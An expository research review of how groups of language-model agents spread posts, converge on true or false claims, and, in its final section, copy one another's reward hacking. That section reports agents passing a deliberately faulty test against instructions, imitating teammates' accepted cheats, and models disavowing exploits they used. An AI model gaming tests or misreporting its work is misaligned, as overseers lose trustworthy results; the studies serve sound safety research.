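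Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the fraction of its contacts that had shared it. Agents that saw 2 of 10 contacts share did so themselves at most 1 percent of the time. Those that saw 20 of 100 share did so 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, even though the fraction was the same. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them had, or about 30 percent. An agent with 152 contacts reached that point after 12 to 18 had shared, or 8 to 12 percent.

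Which post it was affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with probability 0.82 for the gun post, 0.23 for the police post, 0.20 for "Migration must be limited" and 0.02 for "Migration must be stopped".

De Marzo and colleagues had also found that responses change with group size, which Itkin attributed to the difficulty of reading long lists. That can't explain this result, because the prompt states the count. Larger models may still respond differently, and so may people. Baumann and Starnini note that in *Local cascades induced global contagion*, a study of people adopting Skype services, the fraction of contacts a person needed to have adopted first did not appear to depend on how many contacts they had.

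### Repeated exposure

An agent that declines a post may get several more chances to share it. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* of its contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)].

Suppose an agent with three contacts shares a post with probability 0.2 after the first contact shares it, 0.5 after the second and 0.9 after the third. It declines the first two times with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and all three times with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Its *effective response* *F*, the probability that it has shared by each point, is therefore 0.2, 0.6 and 0.96. Even an agent with a 2 percent chance of sharing at each of 20 exposures has a 33 percent chance of sharing eventually.

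The effective response never falls as more contacts share, even though *f* did for some agents with many contacts. An agent behaves exactly as if it had drawn a fixed threshold at the start, like the people in Granovetter's crowds, except that the probability of each threshold depends on the agent's number of contacts. The order in which agents decide therefore doesn't affect how far the post is likely to spread.

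### When a small seed can spread

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes agents that adopt a behavior once a fixed fraction of their neighbors have. If only a tiny fraction of agents start with the behavior, almost no agent has two neighbors with it at first. The behavior can then spread only through agents that adopt it after just one neighbor has, which Watts called *vulnerable*. With a threshold of 18 percent, these are the agents with at most five neighbors, since one in five is 20 percent but one in six is only about 17 percent.

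Watts's *cascade condition* says that a tiny seed can set off a large cascade if each newly active agent activates more than one other on average. For agents that respond with probabilities, the condition is

*G*′(0) = Σₖ *q*ₖ(*k* − 1)*F*(1, *k*) > 1.

Here *q*ₖ is the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent with *k* contacts. Agents with many contacts have more links leading to them, so *q*ₖ is proportional to *k* times the share of agents with *k* contacts. *F*(1, *k*) is the probability that one sharing contact is enough to make an agent with *k* contacts share the post, which can then reach the agent's other *k* − 1 contacts. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) derives Watts's condition by finding when the state in which nobody has adopted becomes unstable.

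For a threshold of 18 percent, the condition holds on large random networks with an average of between about 1 and 5.8 neighbors per agent. Below this range the network is too fragmented, and above it most agents have too many neighbors for a single neighbor to tip them. Watts found a continuous transition at the lower limit and an abrupt one at the upper limit. In 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 neighbors, only one cascade became large. It began with a shock indistinguishable from those in the other trials and reached essentially the whole network.

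For the gun post on the sparse network, *G*′(0) is 0.79. Agents with two contacts contribute 0.27 to this sum, those with three contribute 0.44, and all others contribute 0.08. The values for the other three posts are between 0.03 and 0.33. The condition fails for all four posts, yet a seed of 1.6 percent tipped the gun post in the calculations. Watts's condition applies to a vanishingly small seed, whereas a slightly larger one gives some agents two contacts that share the post. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, had shown that the conditions for a large cascade depend strongly on seed size.

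### Calculating the final size

Baumann and Starnini used Gleeson and Cahalane's equations to predict how far a post spreads. Let *s* be the seed's share of the group, and *u* the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that ends up sharing. That agent was either in the seed or persuaded by its other contacts, so

*u* = *s* + (1 − *s*) Σₖ *q*ₖ*A*(*k*, *u*).

*A*(*k*, *u*) is the probability that an agent with *k* contacts ends up sharing if each of its other *k* − 1 contacts does so with probability *u*. It is the average of *F*(*m*, *k*) over the possible values of *m*:

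*A*(*k*, *u*) = Σₘ C(*k* − 1, *m*) *u*ᵐ(1 − *u*)^(*k* − 1 − *m*) *F*(*m*, *k*),

where C(*k* − 1, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* contacts from *k* − 1.

Suppose every agent has three contacts and the effective response from the example above. Then *A* = 2*u*(1 − *u*) × 0.2 + *u*² × 0.6, or 0.4*u* + 0.2*u*². For a seed of 10 percent, the equation becomes

*u* = 0.1 + 0.9(0.4*u* + 0.2*u*²),

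and its smallest solution is *u* ≈ 0.16. Averaging *F* over all three contacts of a typical agent then gives a final size of about 20 percent, twice the seed.

The equation for *u* has the form *u* = *G*(*u*), and its solutions are called fixed points. The cascade grows from the seed and stops at the smallest fixed point. As the seed gets larger, this fixed point may rise smoothly, so the final size changes gradually. It may also merge with an unstable fixed point and disappear, which makes the final size jump. At the merger, the slope *G*′(*u*) equals 1.

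This is a mean-field theory that keeps each agent's number of contacts but replaces the contacts' actual states with the average *u*. It assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to one another, which is nearly true of the three simulated networks but not of most friendship networks. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) extended such calculations to clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are often linked. Clustering can make a large difference to how far a claim spreads. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) simulated 30 agents that could adopt a claim from their neighbors. The claim reached 67 percent of agents on average in a highly clustered network and 43 percent in a nearly random one with the same number of links.

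### Predicted and observed cascades

Baumann and Starnini calculated the seed at which each post reaches half of the agents:

| Post | Sparse network | Denser network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% (gradual) | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Police should be defunded | 18.7% (gradual) | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration must be stopped | above 30% (gradual) | 21.1% | 13.3% |

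On the sparse network, the final reach of three posts grows smoothly with the seed, while the gun post jumps to about 73 percent of the group. All the other entries are also abrupt transitions. The gun post tips more easily on the sparse network than on the denser one, because an agent with two or three contacts often shares it after seeing just one of them do so.

The language-model groups behaved much as predicted. On the denser network, the share of agents needed as seeds to reach half of the group ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 percent across the four posts, compared with a predicted 5.8 to 21.1 percent. On the hub network, it ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 percent, compared with a predicted 4.4 to 13.3 percent. On the sparse network, the gun post needed about 3 percent rather than the predicted 1.6 percent. Baumann and Starnini attribute most differences near the tipping points to the finite size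 of the groups.

The police post and, to a lesser extent, "Migration must be limited" spread slightly earlier than predicted from the measured responses to them. The cause is unclear, but sampling errors in a few important values of *f* could explain it, since every prediction for a post relies on the same table of measurements.

The hub network was easier to tip than the denser random one, although agents in both had a similar number of contacts on average. Watts had found the opposite for his agents. Under his rule, the agents that one neighbor can tip usually have few neighbors, so they pass the behavior on to few others. Language-model agents with many contacts needed a smaller fraction of those contacts to share a post before sharing it themselves, which probably helps explain the difference. The comparison isn't exact, because Watts started his cascades from a single agent.

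### What goes wrong when the response is averaged

Baumann and Starnini tested whether the number of contacts matters by averaging the measured responses into one curve that depended only on the fraction of contacts that had shared the post, then giving this curve to every agent. The averaged curve overestimated the spread in 11 of the 12 combinations of post and network. On the hub network, it predicted that a seed of at most 1 percent would tip the group, but the correct figures are between 4 and 13 percent.

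The overestimate arises because the average gives every number of contacts the same weight, regardless of how many agents have that number. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11 percent of the hub network but get 94 percent of the weight. The average agent therefore acts like a hub and shares posts too readily.

The gun post on the sparse network was the exception. When a third of an agent's contacts had shared, the averaged response gave a probability of 0.45, but the measured probability for agents with three contacts was 0.82. The prediction missed the large cascade and was wrong by up to about 50 percentage points.

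Counting each number of contacts equally is an easy target, since a researcher who tested randomly chosen agents would mostly meet agents with few contacts. Baumann and Starnini therefore also weighted the average by how many agents have each number of contacts, and by how often a link leads to them. They also tried giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts, to mimic a measurement in one large group. Averaged over the four posts and a range of seeds, the errors in the predicted final size were, in percentage points:

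| Response given to every agent | Sparse | Denser | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, each number of contacts counted once | 10 | 7 | 25 |
| Average weighted by number of agents | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Average weighted by number of links | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 155 contacts, matched by fraction | 40 | 36 | 26 |
| 155 contacts, matched by count | 29 | 48 | 59 |

The weighted averages did better overall but still made substantial errors. When matched by fraction, the large-group response overestimated spread, making every post take off from the smallest seed, because one of three contacts counted as 52 of 155. When matched by count, it underestimated spread, keeping posts from going much beyond the seed, because few agents had enough contacts to reach the necessary number.

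The simple average introduces no error if every agent has the same number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini started with seven contacts per agent and rewired the network to make the numbers less equal, which raised the error from zero to between 17 and 30 points. They could not find a correction factor based on the network alone, because the error still differed by a factor of about two between posts for which responses depended about equally on the number of contacts.

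### Why errors grow near a tipping point

A small error in the response becomes larger as it passes through the network. Suppose it raises *G* by *δ*. The probability *u* then rises by *δ*, which raises *G* by a further *G*′*δ*, and so on. The total change is

*δ*(1 + *G*′ + *G*′² + …) = *δ*/(1 − *G*′).

The factor 1/(1 − *G*′) is the susceptibility. It doubles an error when *G*′ is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *G*′ is 0.9. At the tipping point, *G*′ reaches 1 and the factor becomes infinite.

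Sampling error affects the susceptibility much more when *G*′(0) is close to 1. With 200 queries, the measured probability of 0.82 for the gun post has a standard error of about 0.027, which changes *G*′(0) on the sparse network by about 0.015. Around the actual value of 0.79, the susceptibility would then lie between 4.4 and 5.1. If *G*′(0) were 0.98, the same uncertainty would give a range of 29 to 200. Extra queries are therefore most useful for the combinations of *m* and *k* that agents encounter when the group is close to tipping.

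The same reasoning gives a formula for how far averaging shifts the tipping point. For the police post on the denser network, it predicts a shift of 2.3 percentage points in the seed, which matches the simulations. For "Migration must be limited", it predicts 3.5 points, compared with 3.9 in the simulations. The formula assumes small errors, so it fails on the hub network. There, the averaged response predicts that the post will cascade across most of the group even from seeds at which it would hardly spread.

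### Is the agreement built in?

One objection is that the prediction could hardly have failed. Each agent is memoryless and sees only the post, *m* and *k*, so replacing the language model with a table of *f*(*m*, *k*) must give the same cascades, apart from sampling error. Baumann and Starnini concede that "this agreement is expected".

They reply that it is expected only if the measurement includes everything the agents respond to, and that the failure of the averaged responses shows how easily a researcher can leave something out. This is a good but incomplete answer. The design didn't guarantee that agents would respond to their number of contacts, and a researcher who assumed Watts's rule would have made large errors. The mean-field equations could also have failed in groups of only 1,000. But the experiment doesn't show that groups of more complicated agents are equally predictable,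 and the next section describes a prediction that failed.

Baumann and Starnini suggest describing such agents in increasing detail. A researcher would start with a single response function, then measure one for each persona, then include the agent's history, until the predicted group behavior matches the simulation. The gap between the two at each step would show how much that description of the agent leaves out.

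### Memory, personas and mixed models

The formula for repeated exposure assumes that each decision is independent, so it does not hold for agents with memory. An agent that remembers declining a post might keep declining to stay consistent. Itkin measured how DeepSeek's attitude changed after a series of interactions, and found that past interactions together had 47 percent as much weight as the current one. Only the last few mattered, so a measurement might not need to cover an agent's whole history. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around and played a cooperation game with their neighbors. Memory length affected the group in ways that a test of memoryless agents would not have shown. As memory got longer, the group went from stable cooperative clusters to clusters that repeatedly formed and collapsed, and finally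 to scattered agents that did not cooperate.

Researchers can include agents' memory when it is short, as Flint and colleagues did. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, which uses their tables, agents settled on the same word on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. In one exception, GPT-4o agents almost always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, but always settled on "he" in groups of 100,000 where each agent had four fixed contacts. For one word pair, Llama agents agreed only on networks with few, lasting contacts, because neighbors' memories were correlated there. Mean-field theory ignores such correlations.

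Ignoring differences between personas causes another kind of error. If half of the agents never share a post and the other half share it as soon as one contact does, a test that mixes them would find a 50 percent chance of sharing at every exposure. Treating all agents as average would predict that 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³) have shared after three exposures, but the true figure can't exceed 50 percent. Real personas can differ this much. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that agents told to be skeptical and independent never adopted a claim, while trusting ones adopted it after a single peer had.

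Agents also responded to who endorsed a claim. They accepted one plausible claim after three experts endorsed it, but needed more than nine endorsements from unreliable peers. Banerjee and Moghaddas always measured responses with ten peers and converted each agent's neighbors into a fraction of ten, so their group simulations rely on the assumption that failed for Baumann and Starnini's agents.

Researchers cannot always measure the effects of persona and memory separately. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters gave ordinary agents the memories of an authoritarian agent, and gave authoritarian agents the memories of an ordinary one. Both kinds of agent then behaved partway between the two originals. An agent's persona also influences which memories it forms, so the two change together.

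For groups that mix models, Baumann and Starnini expect to need one response function per model. This should be enough if agents see only a count, because they then can't tell which models their contacts use, but it may not be if agents read one another's arguments. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had a model classify a text, read another model's opposing answer and explanation, and classify the text again. The size of the shift depended mainly on which model was reclassifying the text, but also on which model it was paired with. GPT-OSS 20B was 17 to 79 percent less open to influence from other models than from a copy of itself.

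A model's consistency when tested alone poorly predicted its behavior among other agents. Gemma 27B gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95 percent of the texts in a sarcasm test, yet its average influence score as a listener was 0.89, where 1 is the largest possible shift. Laustsen and colleagues conclude that developers must test models in the combinations they will use. For seven models, that could mean measuring 49 response functions instead of seven, each over the relevant numbers of contacts.

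## Groups of language models judging whether a claim is true

In the cascade experiments, agents saw only how many of their contacts had shared a post, but agents that work on a question together usually read one another's arguments. They can agree on a wrong answer even if most of them start with the right one. Two studies from August and September 2026 tried to predict what such groups conclude. The later study registered a prediction before running any groups, and the prediction failed.

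### Ten thousand groups and one fitted rule

For *Physics of Agents*, Batu El and colleagues ran more than 10,000 groups of language-model agents, nearly all with 32 members. The agents used one of four small models and answered either two-option mathematics problems or political statements that they could accept or reject. In each of eight rounds, an agent read its neighbors' latest messages, answered without reasoning, and wrote two sentences supporting its answer. The prompt grouped the messages by whether the agent tended to agree or disagree with their source. The researchers kept only questions on which the agents' answers varied a lot, because otherwise discussion would have little to change.

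Two order parameters describe each group. The *net opinion* is the average answer, from −1 to 1. *Conviction* measures how consistently each agent answers when asked five times in the same round, whichever side it takes. A group is *indifferent* if conviction is low, *polarized* if conviction is high but the two sides are roughly balanced, and in *consensus* if conviction is high and most agents agree. Most groups began indifferent, and conviction rose over the rounds for every model and both types of question.

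The regimes differ less sharply than their names suggest, because the researchers set the cut-offs so that about a third of all observations fell into each. For example, a group of 32 GPT-4o-mini agents discussing politics counted as indifferent even if 29 repeated their own answer all five times and the other three did so four times.

El and colleagues then fitted a rule much like the one De Nobili used on a grid, but gave each agent its own leaning on the question and used different weights for friendly and unfriendly neighbors. Friendly neighbors always had more weight. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, agents moved slightly toward even their unfriendly neighbors, with whom they supposedly disagreed, which favors consensus over lasting division. Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche (2026), in *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic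 Ising model*, found that a similar rule describes a year of human debate about climate on Twitter.

The researchers tested the rule on new questions, using a scale on which always predicting "no change" scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. The rule scored 75 to 86 when predicting an agent's next answer and 61 to 77 when it had only the starting answers. It also scored about 80 for the next answers in a group of 64 that mixed GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, although the researchers fitted and tested it on the same network.

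For whole groups, the rule predicted how often each of five outcomes, such as an overturned majority, would occur. On average, it was off by about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. It could not reliably predict which outcome a particular group would reach, and repeated runs with the same agents, network and question often ended differently.

El and colleagues also report that the groups operate below a critical temperature, where indifference is unstable. They located this temperature by adding noise to the fitted rule and finding where the net opinion fluctuated most. They did not vary the noise of the language models themselves, so no group of real agents crossed the critical temperature.

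### Why these groups can't reveal a tipping point

In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) used the 6,400 mathematics groups to look for how many agents must start with the correct answer for the group to end up correct. Fukushima concluded that the data cannot show this tipping point, because a question's difficulty affects both the starting majority and the outcome.

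Suppose that 60 percent of agents start out correct on every easy question and 40 percent on every hard one, and that groups always get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. A graph of group outcomes against the share of agents who start out correct would show a jump near 50 percent, even if the starting majority had no influence on the outcome.

The real data look much like this. Differences between questions account for 50 to 99.5 percent of the variance in the starting majority, depending on the model. Among groups that discussed the same question, the correlation between start and outcome was only 0.04 to 0.27. Groups that started with about 40 percent correct almost always settled on one answer for some questions and on the opposite answer for others. An experimenter therefore has to assign the starting opinions to find a tipping point.

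Fukushima also disputes El and colleagues' explanation for why discussion improved the mathematics answers. They concluded that agents with the correct answer influence their neighbors more than agents with a wrong answer do. In his analysis of the same logs, correct and wrong messages had about equal weight in all four models, and his 95 percent intervals exclude the earlier estimates. He attributes the correct answer's advantage to the agents' own tendency to favor it.

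### One agent and its inbox

To predict a group's behavior from a single agent's, Fukushima gave Llama 3.1 8B one of 17 claims about the climate (16 of them false) and up to 12 messages from other agents, then asked for a snap judgment. Across 31,824 queries, he randomized how many messages argued for each side, their order, and whether "true" was option A or B.

The probability that the agent picks the correct side approximately follows

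*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), with *u* = *h* + 0.42*c* − 0.57*w*,

where *c* is the number of messages for the correct side and *w* the number for the wrong side. The *bias* *h* comes from the claim's wording and acts before the agent reads any message. Fukushima describes it as a threshold with the sign reversed, because an agent with a higher *h* needs less support from messages to pick the correct side.

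Fitting all 17 claims together gave an *h* of 0.73, so an agent with an empty inbox answers correctly 67 percent of the time. With three correct and three wrong messages, that falls to 57 percent, because wrong messages had more weight than correct ones.

Weights that shrink as the inbox grows fitted the answers better than constant weights. A correct message raised *u* by 2.11 when it was the only message in the inbox, but by 0.23 when the inbox held 12.

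### From one agent to a predicted threshold

The control parameter in Fukushima's experiment is the number of messages each agent reads. An agent goes through the other 31 agents in random order and always accepts the first as a source. It accepts each later one with probability e^(−*αr*), where *r* is the number of sources it has already accepted. Raising *α* from 0.2 to 1 lowers the average number of messages read from about ten to fewer than four.

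If a share *x* of the group is correct in one round, the expected share in the next is

*F*(*x*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ Σ_c C(*k*, *c*) *x*^*c* (1 − *x*)^(*k* − *c*) *P*(*c*, *k* − *c*),

where *p*ₖ is the share of agents that read *k* messages. This mean-field map treats each message as correct with probability *x*, independently of the others.

Suppose first that every agent reads exactly ten messages. With the values above, the map has stable fixed points at about 1 and 99 percent correct, separated by a tipping point near 50 percent. If every agent reads exactly four, the only fixed point is at 82 percent, and the group reaches it from any starting point. Reading fewer messages makes it easier to escape a wrong consensus, because an agent that sees only wrong messages still answers correctly 18 percent of the time with four messages, but only 0.7 percent of the time with ten.

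Between these cases, the tipping point meets the fixed point for the wrong consensus and both disappear. The transition is abrupt, like the one in Granovetter's crowds. For the networks in the experiment, Fukushima calculated that this happens at *α* = 0.435, when agents read an average of 6.4 of their 31 possible sources. With shrinking weights, the average was about 5.8 sources.

He recorded the prediction and a test for it before running any groups. He counted a group as reaching a wrong consensus if at most 40 percent of its agents were correct after eight rounds. The threshold would be the point at which fewer than 20 percent of groups starting with at most 8 of 32 agents correct reached a wrong consensus.

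### The registered prediction fails

Fukushima ran 1,414 group discussions of four false claims, assigning the starting opinions at random. The wrong consensus persisted throughout the tested range. As the average number of messages fell from about ten to fewer than four, the share of low-starting groups that ended wrong fell from 98 to 75 percent. This drop was in the predicted direction, but 75 percent is still far above the 20 percent required.

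Even when 24 of 32 agents started with the correct answer, the group ended up correct in only 28 to 45 percent of runs, depending on how many messages agents read.

A separate registered prediction came true. In 300 of the runs, the prompt also stated the agent's current answer. With constant weights, the wrong consensus should have vanished below about six messages in these runs, while with shrinking weights it should have lasted down to about three. It lasted in at least 97 percent of low-starting groups, as predicted with shrinking weights. But Fukushima later found that, with the correct biases for these claims, both versions predict a wrong consensus, so the result only slightly favors shrinking weights.

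### A bias that did not transfer

To find out what had gone wrong, Fukushima compared the agents' answers in the group runs with what the single-agent rule predicted from the same inboxes. With the message weights from the 17 calibration claims, the rule predicted the answers well as long as each of the four test claims had its own bias. Those biases ranged from 0.16 to 0.55, compared with an average of 0.94 for the calibration claims when he estimated their biases individually.

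A small change in bias can reverse the direction in which a group moves, because the bias affects every agent in every round. The earlier agent with three messages on each side picks the correct side 57 percent of the time if *h* is 0.73, but only 46 percent of the time if *h* is 0.3.

With the right biases, the theory predicts that three of the four claims lead to a wrong consensus no matter how many agents start out correct, at every number of messages tested. For the fourth claim, it predicts that at least about 70 percent of agents must start out correct to avoid a wrong consensus, except when agents read very few messages. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds with these biases, the final share of correct agents typically differed from the observed share by about 9 percentage points. Groups that started with at least 20 correct agents usually ended with somewhat more correct agents than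 the simulation predicted, and he has not found out why.

The message weights therefore transferred between sets of claims, but the bias differed between claims and even between two prompts about the same claim. Fukushima had chosen the 17 calibration claims because the model was nearly neutral about them in a bare prompt. In the full prompt, which added a persona and messages, their biases ranged from −0.70 to 3.03. He could arguably have foreseen the failure, since he had selected the four test claims for being close to neutral in the full prompt and then predicted their outcomes using an average bias from other claims.

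Making such a prediction for a new claim requires measuring the bias for that claim. This is practical when the claim is known in advance. In later experiments, Fukushima used 336 queries per claim, fewer than the roughly 500 that a single group of 32 agents needs for eight rounds. Measuring the bias is harder when agents choose their own topics or restate a claim as they discuss it.

### Too few rounds to see the threshold

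The other problem was that, just past an abrupt transition, a group still takes a long time to move through the region where the fixed point used to be.

In the simplified map, if every agent reads exactly six messages and *h* is 0.73, any group eventually reaches a correct majority. But a group that starts with 4 of 32 agents correct has only about 29 percent correct after eight rounds, which the test would count as a wrong consensus. The group passes 50 percent correct around round 15.

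Fukushima found the same thing when he simulated his registered rule on the actual networks. After eight rounds, wrong outcomes fell below 20 percent only when agents read about five messages, rather than the predicted 6.4. His test would therefore have missed the predicted threshold even if the biases had been right.

But the delay can't explain the whole failure. When agents read fewer than four messages, the registered rule predicted that 0.1 percent of low-starting groups would have a wrong consensus after eight rounds, but 75 percent did, a gap that only the wrong bias can explain.

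### Agreeing with a claim and its opposite

There are three possible explanations for the groups' drift toward false claims. The groups favored false content, they followed mistaken beliefs the model had learned in training, or they tended to affirm whatever the claim asserted. Before collecting more data, Fukushima wrote down what each explanation implied for true claims and for reworded versions of the four false ones.

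He reversed the claims with as few changes to the wording as possible. For example, "Sea level rise is decelerating" became "Sea level rise is not decelerating", which changed the correct answer from false to true but kept the subject the same.

The groups affirmed both the original false claims and their true rewordings. In comparable runs, an average of at most 43 percent of agents ended up correct about the originals, compared with at least 98 percent for the rewordings. Groups also accepted three other true claims from every starting split, even when only 4 of 32 agents began correct. Neither a preference for false content nor a fixed belief about the subject can explain these results, because the groups' position on the facts reversed when the wording changed.

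For example, given a bare prompt, the model agreed only 34 percent of the time with the claim that the polar bear population has not been growing, but groups still ended up affirming the claim.

The evidence covers one model and a few climate claims. For that model, more discussion does not correct misinformation phrased as an assertion. An experiment that used only true, affirmative claims would have made the same groups look good at finding the truth.

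### A second model with tipping points

Fukushima repeated the procedure with Qwen3 8B, measuring each claim's bias and weights separately. Most groups rejected one true claim unless a large majority of their agents started out accepting it. The predicted tipping point was about 70 percent, and the observed values were between 69 and 75 percent.

In the larger of two experiments, he measured how single agents responded to 20 new claims and chose eight of the claims for group discussions. He tested each claim with agents reading an average of about eight messages and again with about five and a half, for a total of 16 conditions and 256 runs. In 15 conditions, the theory correctly predicted whether the group had a tipping point or always ended up correct. In the other, it predicted a tipping point at 9 percent of agents correct, but even groups that started with 2 of 32 correct (about 6 percent)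 reached the right answer.

In the eleven conditions with both a predicted and an observed tipping point, the predictions ranged from 3 to 58 percent and were off by 4 percentage points on average. All fell within the 95 percent intervals of the observed values, but those intervals were 14 to 26 points wide because Fukushima ran only two groups from each start. The close match between the predicted and observed order of the tipping points is therefore better evidence for the predictions. None of the 20 candidate claims was predicted to lead to a wrong answer from every start, the outcome that had dominated with Llama.

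Fukushima still counts the disappearance of the wrong consensus, the subject of the original prediction, as unobserved, though some of the Qwen results come close. For one reworded claim, 9 of 10 groups that started with 4 correct agents ended wrong when agents read about eight messages, and none did when they read about five and a half. The theory predicted this change. But the experiment tested only a few message levels and, for this claim, no groups that started with fewer than 4 correct agents. It therefore can't show exactly where the wrong consensus disappears, or whether it would still survive if fewer agents started out correct.

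Fukushima tested Llama 3.3 70B only as a single agent, using the four false claims and their rewordings. With no messages to read, it rejected all four false claims every time and accepted three of the four rewordings every time. It was unsure about the fourth, on polar bears. When it read messages, those calling a claim true had 1.03 times the weight of those calling it false, compared with 1.94 times for the 8B model reading the same messages.

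The larger model therefore showed no sign of the tendency to affirm, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.66 to 1.64, so a moderate tendency is still possible. The model also belongs to a later generation, so the difference may not be due to size. He never ran groups of these larger agents, so it is unknown whether they would find the truth.

### What came before the data and what came after

Fukushima's successes differ in how much he had committed to before seeing the groups' behavior:

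| Result | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's wrong consensus vanishes below 6.4 messages | Registered before the group runs | Failed |
| Claim-specific biases explain Llama's wrong consensus | Calculated after the group runs | Close match |
| Groups affirm reworded claims | One of three registered alternatives | Confirmed |
| Rule for choosing the eight Qwen claims | Registered before their data | Followed |
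| Qwen's tipping points | Single agents measured before the group runs, final calculation afterward | 15 of 16 conditions matched |

The registrations were dated files in his own project records, not entries in a public registry. The Qwen result is stronger than an explanation after the fact because the fit used no group outcomes, but the outcomes could still have influenced his choice of the final method of calculation. They probably had little influence on whether he found a tipping point, because he had already classified the conditions when he chose the eight claims, and the final method changed only one of the 16 classifications.

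## Experiments on cheating that spreads between agents

Fukushima's agents only stated opinions, but agents that do practical work can also copy one another's misconduct. Researchers have mainly studied *reward hacking*, or earning a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI-testing organisation METR, describes models that exploited errors in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for such cheating attempted it.

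Some models cheat far more than others. In tests by the safety company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Such tests can't show what a model does after it sees a teammate cheat.

### A test that no honest program could pass

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Vaid preregistered the design, analysis and predictions of each experiment. About 80 percent of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and the figures below are for that model unless another is named.

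Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it broke the rules to pass the faulty test.

In most experiments, a submission counted as a cheat only if a detection program flagged it and a language model that wasn't shown what the agent had seen confirmed the flag. About a fifth of the program's flags were wrong in the first experiment, but after a revision, over 99 percent were right.

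Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most conditions, the record labeled code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. It therefore showed successful cheats as accepted and correct solutions as rejected.

### What one accepted cheat changed

Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

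That comparison could exaggerate the effect if teams with a cheater tend to have problems that tempt every agent more. Vaid therefore also set the number of accepted cheats in the record directly. Adding one accepted cheat to a record with none raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

The 44 percent for Luna is probably due to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases with nothing to copy, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. In teams whose instructions included the sentence, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Testing single agents without the sentence would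 not have revealed this effect.

All five OpenAI models and two small open models copied accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though that is too few to rule out a cheating rate of a few percent.

Cheating also carried over to new tasks, mainly within a single conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70 percent of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had seen an empty record.

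### Rejections and warnings

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection if other agents could still read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them in the record, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat also cheated. That rate was well above the 7 percent for agents working alone but about the same as the first-round rate in teams with an empty record, so it is unclear how much the rejected cheats contributed.

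Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, but they also learn a method that works from it. In another experiment, 81 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat, and 74 still did when Vaid removed only the labels.

Other measures had very different effects:

| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
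| A note admitting that the test was faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| An honest agent's note in the record | 96% | 93% |
| One honest warning in the team chat, cheat unlabeled | 76% | 15% |
| Two honest warnings in the team chat, cheat unlabeled | 76% | 3% |

Warnings worked much better if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was labeled as accepted.

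### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks to test how far cheating would spread. In each, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The other 191 were ordinary agents, and each saw the latest code from six neighbors, without labels. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

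On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent.

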